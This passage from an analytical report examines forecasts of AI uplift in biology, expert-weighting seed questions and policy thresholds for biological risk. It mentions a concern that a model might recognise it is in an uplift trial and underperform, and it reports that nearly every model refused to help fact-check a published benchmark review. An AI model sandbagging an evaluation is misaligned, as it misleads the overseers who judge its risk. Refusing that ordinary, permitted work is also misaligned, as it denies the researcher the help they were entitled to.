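Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts. For biosecurity experts, Parry and colleagues report only that the medians fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters.

| | People | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
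| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27 per cent success for the AI group was clearly too high. It implied about 21 successes among the 77 participants, but there were four. Allowing for chance, that result is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 13 per cent, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16 per cent. The forecasts for the internet group were more accurate. Five of its 76 participants succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 15 per cent. That range includes the overall median forecast of 12 per cent but not the virologists' 30 per cent.

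The trial provides less evidence about the forecasters' view of uplift. Their medians imply that AI would make success a little more than twice as likely (27 divided by 12), and that ratio is just inside the trial's confidence interval. An analyst revising a risk model to reflect the trial therefore has good reason to lower the share of beginners who succeed, but less reason to remove the effect of AI.

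Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have practised a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the statistical support for ranking the three groups is weak. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts, and none of the four differences was significant at the 5 per cent level. The smallest p-value was 0.065, for the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group. The p-value for the superforecasters' lower forecast for the internet group was 0.73.

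Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew new samples from the forecasters' answers. The groups came out in the same order on both forecasts in more than 75 per cent of these samples. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, but it may have differed in up to a quarter of the samples.

The evidence that the virologists did worst is somewhat better. When Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, no virologist was among the top 15. If the groups had been equally good, that would have happened about once in 65 times.

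Even a reliable ranking would rest on one trial, in which low forecasts happened to be right. A forecast of zero on both questions would have missed the two results by a total of 11.8 percentage points, slightly less than the superforecasters' medians did. In the 2022 tournament, caution made forecasts of the AI test results less accurate, and superforecasters did worse than experts. Superforecasters may have predicted the laboratory trial well because they had better judgement about beginners, or because they generally expect less to change.

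### Trials with newer models

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one. By then they knew the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They expected that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030.

The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, perhaps too closely. The middle half of their answers ran from 6 to 7.5 per cent, a range of 1.5 percentage points, when a single participant in a group of 77 accounts for 1.3. They seem to have moved to the number they had just seen and added a little for progress. That approach would have worked badly on the virology test.

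A later analysis of the trial's records gives a reason to expect more. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task's planning step, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in the laboratory and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 went on to succeed.

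Only 29 of the 56 people had a sound plan, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice, which better models can correct, therefore appears to explain much of the low success rate. If all 56 had had sound plans and only 12 had succeeded, lack of manual skill would look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. However, nobody knows whether the people with unworkable plans would have succeeded with good ones, since they may also have been worse in the laboratory.

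Righetti, who helped run the trial, adds in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that such trials measure people's skill with AI as well as the AI itself. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, for example, though a picture might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. He still thinks the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four leading models while it was under way. Righetti would like such trials to happen about twice a year.

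Other studies have found larger effects on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds attempted longer programming tasks. Across the tests, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). Yet they did worse than the models did alone, so they did not get everything the models could offer. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give statistically significant results. It recommends that future studies concentrate on how AI helps people and put less emphasis on significance.

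AI companies also run trials before they release a model, often with trained biologists instead of beginners. In April 2026, Anthropic included two such trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, participants wrote plans for a virology procedure, and none produced a complete plan. Those who used the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for the older of two earlier models and 6.6 for the newer. The newer of those two probably did not give worse help than the older, so the figures probably reflect differences between small groups of people as well as between models.

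The card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June, describes a trial in which five teams of three planned a hypothetical catastrophe. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, six pairs each had a biologist and an expert in using AI. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs with one. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no pair worked without AI, so we can't tell from the exercise how large the advantage would have been without the model.

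Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination* objects that much of that conclusion depends on human exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that no outside body checked it.

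The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports larger exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results for two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and fourteen in the second said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But in the first scenario, no report from this or any earlier exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher danger threshold, but doubts that such exercises will give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

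People's own estimates of how much AI helped them are weak evidence of uplift. In Active Site's trial, participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Only a comparison group can show which of them was right. None of the company exercises repeats the trial's laboratory tasks, so their results do not test the forecast of 7 per cent for 2026, even though they show more capable models and better plans.

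### Whether accurate forecasters see the risk differently

If good forecasters also tended to give higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk, a decision-maker might reasonably lean towards their view. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who predicted the trial best (the top fifth) had put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at a median of 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. After the results came out, the medians fell to 0.10 per cent for the top fifth and 0.2 per cent for everyone who answered the second survey.

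The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In a group of 15, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the fourth lowest answer to the fourth highest. For the top fifth, that interval is about 0.01 to 0.7 per cent, and 0.3 per cent is well within it.

A more basic problem is that all 12 questions came from one trial in which most forecasts were too high, so the scoring favoured people who tend to give low numbers. Questions about AI test scores might have put different people in the top fifth, and perhaps produced a higher estimate of the risk.

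Six of the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best lowered their estimate of outbreak risk after seeing the results. That is 40 per cent, the same share as among all 65 who answered again. This is also puzzling, because the best forecasters should have been the least surprised by the trial and so had less reason to change their minds. Even they may have expected more from AI than the trial found. They had also seen everyone else's answers by then, which could have drawn them towards the group. Parry and colleagues found that estimates of the risk were much closer together in the second survey, but some of that agreement may come from forecasters copying each other rather than from the evidence.

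The 2022 tournament was a broader test, with 38 resolved questions covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of several long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's median for the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, which differed a hundredfold.

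Part of the explanation may be that the questions were poor at identifying skill. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. A good score may therefore mostly reflect a willingness to predict that things will carry on as before. A weak measure of skill would hide a real link between accuracy and views about risk, so the result does not rule one out.

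The tournament's results suggest that weighting participants by their accuracy would have done little to change its risk estimates. Combining their forecasts had a much clearer benefit. The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But accuracy could still have varied a good deal within each group, and the Institute's summary does not compare the median with a performance-weighted forecast.

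Researchers can also check forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe by seeing whether their answers are consistent. In the tournament, the median probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 3 per cent among biorisk experts and 0.8 per cent among superforecasters. But the experts' median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe could happen. The experts' answers do not strictly contradict each other, because they might have had in mind other routes to catastrophe or dates after 2050. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when researchers will be able to check whether accuracy over eight years is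 correlated with particular views of the risk, even if accuracy over two or three years was not.

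## What seed questions for AI uplift in biology would have to satisfy

The questions in the 2022 tournament and those that Parry and colleagues asked about the laboratory trial were not designed to weight experts on biological risk, and neither set would be a good basis for doing so. Users of the classical model have published criteria for choosing suitable questions.

### The published criteria

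Quigley, Colson and colleagues (2018) give the usual definition of a seed question in *Elicitation in the Classical Model*, but many useless questions also fit it. Cooke and Goossens warn in their procedures guide that no reliable recipe exists for writing good seed questions, and Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, found little detailed guidance. The published criteria largely agree, however.

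A seed question should draw on the knowledge needed to answer the target question. Cooke and Goossens call a question "domain" if it falls squarely within the expert's field, and "adjacent" if the expert could only make an educated guess. They advise against general-knowledge questions and prefer predictions to questions about existing results. On their rough scale, a domain prediction gets three pluses, an adjacent question about an existing result gets one, and the other two combinations get two each. Hanea and Nane call adjacent questions about existing results a last resort. They also show that a small change in the target can make a domain question adjacent. In their example, figures for *Salmonella* infections in several Dutch provinces are domain seeds if the target is infections in those provinces, but arguably only adjacent ones if the target is infections in the whole country.

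Hanea and Nane want seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. They also advise against mixing yes-or-no questions with questions about quantities when using the classical model.

Seed questions must also have the right difficulty. Hemming and colleagues rule out questions that people can easily guess and questions too hard for an expert to form a judgement. Hanea and Nane also rule out pure memory tests, because target questions usually require experts to weigh several uncertainties at once. A question from the right field can still fail, as in a space debris study that Cooke and Goossens describe in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*. The seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in different years between 1961 and 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random.

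Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people with knowledge of the field review the questions. This is partly for credibility. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that decision-makers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seeds fairly test skill on the targets.

The recommended number of seed questions has gradually risen. Cooke and Goossens ask for at least 10 in each subfield, and Hemming and colleagues report that 10 to 15 is usual. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 targets, though they base this on experience rather than studies of how quickly experts tire.

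A study of the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe, met most of these criteria. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and the cost of using lake water in 2006, before government agencies had released the figures. The target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. Nobody could observe the lakes without invasive species, so the seeds tested only the experts' knowledge of the lakes as they were. Uplift involves a similar comparison, between what people achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. In a randomised trial, researchers observe people both with and without AI, so the results could provide seeds for both sides of the comparison.

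### How well public results fit

Four kinds of public result could supply seeds for a panel on AI and biology. None meets all the criteria.

| Public result | What it tests | Can experts look up the answer? | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | How far people get with a task, with and without AI | Not before publication | Few trials, each with many related results |
| Benchmark scores | How fast AI models improve | Not for future models | Many, but often correlated |
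| Expert baselines | How hard a benchmark is for specialists | Usually | Few |
| Records of past events | How often accidents, outbreaks or attacks happen | Usually | Very few deliberate attacks |

Uplift trials measure the quantities closest to those that biologists must estimate for a risk model. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the trial's results were known, so for the virologists these were domain predictions, the kind that Cooke and Goossens rate most highly. Trial results also suit the question format that Cooke and Goossens recommend. They advise analysts to describe a large group and ask how many of its members will have some characteristic, such as how many of a million pumps will fail within 1,000 hours, rather than ask experts how uncertain they are about a probability. The share of beginners who complete a laboratory task fits this format, but the probability of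 an epidemic in one particular year does not, because there is no large group to count.

Trial results are also noisy. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, an expert who knew this would still need a 90 per cent range of about two to nine successes in a group of 77 to allow for chance. A seed question about such a small group therefore tests whether experts allow for sampling error as well as whether they understand beginners.

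Seed questions are most useful where experts disagree, since a question that everyone answers alike cannot separate good experts from bad ones. Righetti writes in his METR post that experts disagreed strongly about how well beginners would do without AI until the trial provided a baseline. By that standard, the result for the internet-only group was an especially good test.

AI companies' trials are weaker candidates because a seed needs an answer that everyone trusts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic's trials are not standardised, that outsiders cannot replicate them, and that the company reported uplift figures from small samples without confidence intervals. They add that a model might recognise that it is in a trial and underperform. An expert who correctly judged how much the model could help would then score worse than one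 who underestimated it.

Benchmark scores are much more plentiful. Developers publish them with most new models, so an analyst can often check forecasts within months. Forecasting these scores tests judgement about the pace of AI progress, which a risk model needs when it estimates the chance that a capability will arrive by a certain date. The scores provide much less information about what people will be able to do with that capability. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that is mostly about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Benchmarks also stop being useful as seed questions once models score near the maximum, as Anterola and colleagues report for one set of written questions, because anyone can then guess the next result.

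Expert baselines, such as the virologists' average on the virology test, show how hard specialists find practical problems, which is relevant to judging whether AI could replace a specialist. But a benchmark usually has only one or two such figures, and its developers publish them prominently, so many people in the field will remember them.

Records of past events have the opposite strengths to laboratory results. They provide evidence about how often people attempt attacks and how far outbreaks spread, but not about the effect of current AI. Deliberate attacks are rare and, according to Anterola and colleagues, differ widely in who carried them out and how. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents are more common, but they are at best indirect evidence for a forecast of deliberate attacks. A question about a well-known historical total would also be a memory test. Colson and Cooke suggest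 avoiding this by analysing existing data in new combinations or subgroups, so that the answer comes from public records but nobody has seen it.

### From the laboratory to attackers and epidemics

Even excellent seed questions about laboratory work would test only part of a risk estimate. Anterola and colleagues write that analysts in cybersecurity can compare their estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm with records, and correct their mistakes. In biology, they can't do this for any of the three. Structured elicitation may therefore improve the estimates, but it cannot validate them, because the attacks in question have never happened.

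There may be no experts who can predict how many people will try to cause an epidemic. Colson and Cooke cite a warning by Granger Morgan that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. If it doesn't exist here, no set of seed questions can identify it, even if the missing data becomes available.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also saw only a loose connection between laboratory success and epidemics. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of beginners with AI succeeded in a future trial, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did, so a tenfold rise in success went with roughly a fourfold rise in risk. They expected a stronger connection between the trial's results and success at a longer laboratory procedure. This fits the view that a good record on trial questions is better evidence of judgement about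 laboratory work than about epidemics.

There is little direct evidence in any field on how well skill carries over from seeds to targets. In their 1999 guide, Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that nobody had proved that it does when the seeds are adjacent questions about existing results. Their later review describes a rare case in which the answers to the targets became known. Five property specialists forecast office rents in large Dutch cities as seeds and rents for an investment firm's own buildings as targets. One expert gave the least informative ranges both on the seeds and over all the questions, and another gave the most informative ranges on both. Habits of caution and confidence therefore seem to have carried over, at least between these two kinds of rent.

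A study of Dutch flood defences extrapolated further from its seed questions to its targets. The seeds concerned water levels about 2 metres above a baseline, and the targets concerned levels above 3.5 metres. An expert might reasonably use the same understanding of water for both, since they differ in degree. Predicting a terrorist's intentions requires a different kind of knowledge from predicting beginners' results in a laboratory.

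When no relevant seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens recommend that the analyst give up on an empirically tested consensus and either survey the range of expert opinion or give equal influence to the groups with a stake in the result. The joint European and American nuclear study did something similar when it weighted the experts on most panels by performance but those on its late health panel equally, because that panel lacked seed questions. A biological risk model could likewise use performance weights for laboratory factors and equal weights for attackers' intentions. But equal weights would then apply to some of the factors about which experts are least certain and for which identifying the best judges would help most.

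### Related questions, known answers and ageing models

Questions from a single trial are related, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If a forecaster's errors on any two of the 12 trial questions had a correlation of 0.3, the 12 would provide about as much information about that forecaster's average error as three independent questions. Twelve questions spread evenly over four unrelated trials, with the same correlation within each trial, would be equivalent to seven or eight. Cooke and Goossens allow several seeds from one experiment if the full set draws on enough separate experiments. In the flood study, they counted 47 related seeds as ten when comparing the experts with those in other studies.

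Large trials of AI in biology are rare, so suitable seed questions are hard to find. Righetti notes that Active Site's trial directly tested only one threat, beginners using AI. Trials with teams of experts would provide different evidence, but such teams are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define. Adding benchmark scores as seeds would help less than it seems, because many scores are highly correlated even across different subjects, as Righetti also observes.

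In any small field, experts may already know the answers to seed questions. The trial's results have been public since early 2026, so questions about its main findings can no longer test anyone who follows the subject. Questions that ask for predictions avoid this problem entirely. For results that already exist, Colson and Cooke suggest using unpublished data and forthcoming reports, while Cooke and Goossens advise against naming the source of the data during the elicitation. Hanea and Nane add that any background reading the analyst sends out must not contain the answers, and that experts who take part remotely should answer seed questions during a video call with the facilitator, which makes it harder to search for the answers.

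Reviewing the seed questions also leaves fewer experts for the formal elicitation. Hanea and Nane exclude the judgements of anyone who helped write or check the questions, because those people have already seen them. Few people understand both AI and virology, so giving up two of them for the review is a real loss.

Models also change faster than researchers can finish trials. A seed about a 2025 model may resolve in 2026, while the target concerns the models of 2028. Hanea and Nane describe a similar problem with a parasite that had only recently begun to infect a species of oyster. No data existed for that pair, so the analysts used seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. For AI, the equivalent would be seeds about older models, which are useful only if the experts who understood those models also understand their successors. Results for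 people without AI should stay relevant longer, since beginners' manual skills are unlikely to change much in three years.

Righetti suggests that when decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as developers release new models. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. A continuous trial would also supply a steady stream of predictions with known outcomes.

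Repeated trials could make the questions too easy, however. Forecasters' expectations for a 2026 repeat already cluster just above the 2025 result, and if success rates change slowly, repeating the last figure will earn a good score. Cooke and Goossens report that experts in a study of the Amsterdam stock exchange forecast each day's opening price extremely well, but no better than a simple prediction from historical averages. Seed questions of this kind can show that experts' ranges are reliable without showing that the experts know anything beyond what a simple rule would predict.

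### Mixed panels

Anterola and colleagues want biological risk panels to include biosecurity specialists, people who can judge how realistic an attack is, and biodefence practitioners who know how well protective measures work. Many existing panels also include superforecasters, who have no particular field. A seed question in one panellist's domain can be adjacent to another's or meaningless to them.

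One option is to give everyone seeds from every field. With three fields and ten seeds for each, every expert would answer 30 questions before reaching a target question, or 45 with the 15 seeds per field that Hanea and Nane recommend. Cooke and Goossens find that fatigue sets in after about two hours. Security analysts could still score well on biology by giving wide ranges, as Carla did with food prices, but it is unclear whether such a score should increase their influence over a question about virology. Hanea and Nane write that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields.

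The other option is a separate panel, with its own seeds, for each field. Hanea and Nane recommend considering this if resources allow. Cooke and Goossens suggest eight experts per panel as a rule of thumb, so three fields would need 24 people. Separate panels also conflict with the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which keeps the same group for the whole exercise because estimating one factor often helps experts estimate the others. For example, a virologist who never considers who the attackers are may misjudge how much laboratory skill to assume.

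### Questions too hazardous to publish

Some seed questions about biology would be hazardous to publish, because a precise and verified answer could help an attacker decide what to try. Withholding them would conflict with openness, which is one of the main arguments for the classical model. Hanea and Nane ask analysts to publish all their questions and state which kind each one is, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

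A possible compromise is to show hazardous questions only to competent peer reviewers. Cooke and Goossens's rules for protecting experts' identities already restrict access in this way. Analysts publish the panel's names separately from the anonymous answers, and only competent peer reviewers can see who gave which answer. The rules are meant to spare experts from harassment, legal trouble and conflicts with their employers. Applying the same restriction to hazardous questions would still satisfy the principle of accountability in Cooke and Goossens's later review, which requires that competent reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the results.

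Confidential seeds have an advantage, since experts can't look up the answers. Hanea and Nane mention unpublished official reports as a typical source. But outsiders could check only the arithmetic, not whether the questions are relevant, which is the part most open to dispute. A government might accept the word of a few reviewers with security clearance, but critics who already suspect the panel of exaggerating or understating the risk would have little reason to do so.

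Even work on published material can run into restrictions. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check the review of biosecurity benchmarks, but nearly every model refused because of the subject, and Turner eventually checked it by hand. Analysts who use AI models to draft or check seed questions may well meet the same refusals.

### Training experts without ranking them

Calibration exercises resemble seed questions, but analysts use them to train experts, not to set weights. Experts answer practice questions, see the true values and learn whether their ranges are too narrow. The training sessions in the joint nuclear study typically lasted two days and included such an exercise. Cooke and Goossens report that a typical study uses about five practice questions.

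Most of the obstacles don't apply to an exercise, because it doesn't rank anyone. Cooke and Goossens allow questions about experiments that the experts may already know. Hanea and Nane report that some analysts choose an unrelated subject, such as the weather, so that experts can concentrate on how they express uncertainty. An exercise about the weather creates no biological hazard and does not go out of date when a developer releases a new model.

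In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues called for calibration training in biological risk panels because panellists must reason about attacks that have not occurred. They also asked for a structured way of drawing out disagreements, but did not propose weighting experts by their results. SaferAI justifies its own exercises differently, saying that specialists may have little experience of estimating probabilities.

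Training is a sensible minimum but a poor substitute for seed questions. After a morning's practice, an expert may give better ranges for temperatures and still be badly overconfident about virology, and five questions are too few to detect this. Without seed questions, nobody can tell whether the training improved the expert's estimates in biology.

Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a 2026 workshop, describe calibration against known outcomes as a major unresolved problem for AI risk models. They say researchers could adapt ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of people and AI systems. It does not yet include the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

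## How much weight policy should give to elicited risk figures

Governments and AI companies have to decide on biological safeguards now, without a validated expert panel to advise them. Some researchers would use today's estimates to justify particular safeguards, while others would keep the estimates out of public policy. Most fall in between and disagree mainly about which decisions the estimates should determine.

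### From an estimate to a safeguard

Righetti comes closest to basing action on a risk estimate. His AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year. He concludes that AI with these capabilities would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" and would probably need targeted safeguards. The estimate justifies where the threshold is set, but evidence of a capability would trigger the safeguards, such as a trial result showing that AI enables many more science graduates to do demanding laboratory work.

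Righetti's figure is only loosely comparable with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The definition covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, and events that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The 12,000 deaths satisfy the first part, but $100 billion falls short of the second. The definition also describes how bad a single event would be, whereas Righetti's figure is an average over many years, most of which have no such event. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, his central estimate, would be severe harm whether its yearly probability was 1 per cent or one in a billion. The definition therefore can't serve as a rule for action until someone adds a probability to it.

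The result also depends on whose estimates are used. In the same AI scenario, the median estimate of Righetti's six expert reviewers rose only from 5,000 expected deaths a year to 7,000. That increase of 2,000 barely counts as "thousands", and it equals $17.5 billion at the same value per life.

Righetti also plots the risk on a chart adapted from the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the main emergencies the country could face. In the AI scenario, an attack moves into a more worrying part of the chart. Placing a risk in a broad band of likelihood and impact takes less precision than comparing it with a single cutoff, though an estimate as uncertain as his could still span several bands. He compares targeted safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them, and says governments should weigh the expected deaths against other priorities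 such as natural pandemics.

### Informing a decision without settling it

Some industries let risk figures settle decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant that exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

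Koessler and colleagues see advantages in similar risk thresholds for AI. A company that has fixed its threshold in advance can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help regulators treat biological and cyber risks consistently. But there are few past AI incidents to learn from, so the estimates rely heavily on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that, for now, companies should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and as one consideration among several when deciding whether to release a model. A company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release wouldn't automatically be blocked.

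Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask different people about different steps of an attack. Performance weighting might help a little, because a company that had to weight its panel by seed scores couldn't quietly favour the experts with the lowest estimates. But the company could still choose the panel, the seed questions and the formula for combining the answers.

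The scope of a threshold can matter as much as its level. The US regulator of rocket launches once limited each of three dangers to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. By the same logic, the limit for attacks by one to five people, the only kind Righetti considers, should be stricter than the limit for all human-caused epidemics.

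Koessler and colleagues would usually assess the absolute increase in risk from AI, but they note that it is unclear whether the baseline for that increase should include competitors' models. If it does, every company can argue that its own model adds little because similar ones are already available.

### What the current rules ask for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework rather than a standard shared by all companies, so the law's effect depends heavily on what each company puts in its framework.

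The European Union's AI Act uses training computation, rather than a risk estimate, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and providers of these models must evaluate them and assess and mitigate the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable for deciding which models need a closer look but not whether a risky activity may go ahead. Anterola and colleagues see the Act's code of practice as one possible route to an enforceable common standard.

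The companies base their own policies on capabilities and judgement. The table gives the lower biological threshold for each of the three main developers, from the policy versions that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Company and date of policy | What crosses the threshold | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known kinds of weapon | An argument about the model, with no deciding test named in advance |
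| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm, but with no figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Evidence of capability |

None of the three policies requires an estimate of the yearly probability of an attack. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as if it had crossed the threshold, although the company said it had no definitive evidence of this. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that even its lower threshold was too vague for anyone to be confident whether a model had passed it. It added that many existing models would already give the "significant help" described in its higher threshold if the threshold were read literally, and that it would probably revise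 the wording.

Anthropic has also used a numerical signal, which illustrates the danger of false precision. In its uplift trials, it looked for a twofold improvement in participants' scores for written laboratory plans. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the second result gives almost no reason to think the true improvement was below twofold rather than above it.

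### A numerical minimum for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' thresholds into a common numerical minimum. They produced an illustrative version for cyberattacks but concluded that there was too little evidence to do the same for biology. No single biological test is hard enough to distinguish the best models, accepted across companies, and relevant to every stage of an attack. No one has published suitable expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, either.

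They do describe the rule they would like to use once those estimates exist. Analysts would run a simulation to combine the experts' estimates for each stage into a distribution for how many times more likely AI makes a successful attack. Companies would have to apply safeguards if the 90th percentile of that distribution were above a preset level and the uplift came from the practical stages where attackers now get stuck. If the level were two, the first condition would mean at least a one in ten chance that AI more than doubles the success rate.

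Under such a rule, the weighting method could determine whether safeguards apply, even if it left the median unchanged. Suppose an equally weighted pool has a median uplift of 1.3 and a 90 per cent range from 0.57 to 3.0. If the distribution is lognormal, its 90th percentile is about 2.5, which is high enough for safeguards to apply. A performance-weighted pool with the same median and half the width on a logarithmic scale has a range from 0.86 to 2.0. Its 90th percentile is about 1.8, which is too low. In the pooled studies from other fields, performance weighting roughly halved the ranges but also made them somewhat less accurate on held-back seeds. A regulator using such a rule would need to choose the weighting method before seeing the experts' answers.

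The proposed minimum also targets much larger attacks than the laws do. SB 53's definition covers an incident with just over 50 deaths, whereas the companies wrote their thresholds with mass casualties in mind. A model could therefore fall below the minimum and still create a risk that the law covers.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI should have no role in public policy. Much of their argument also bears on estimates for rare epidemics. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can help do so only if it rests on good evidence or a sound theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small collisions, but Narayanan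 and Kapoor think forecasters have nothing comparable for extinction caused by AI.

They also argue that a good track record can't make up for this, because exaggerating small risks hardly affects ordinary scores. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, one might always report the true probability while the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. An analyst would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better. A typical panel has only ten or fifteen seed questions, far too few to detect this kind of exaggeration.

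In a biological risk estimate, the objection applies more to the number of people who would attempt an attack than to factors researchers can measure, such as the number of trained biologists. An error in the estimated number of attackers directly affects the final figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a test, because forecasters can build a relevant track record. For catastrophic risks, they recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The reply is fair because their rule would exclude any measure whose only benefit is preventing an AI-enabled attack, even a cheap one.

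Replacing the numbers with words would not solve the problem either. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers qualitative language alone inadequate for describing uncertainty. He thinks elicited probabilities can add value to other evidence, provided experts on the subject know enough to make informed predictions. But in slides for a related talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

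### Reporting the strength of the evidence

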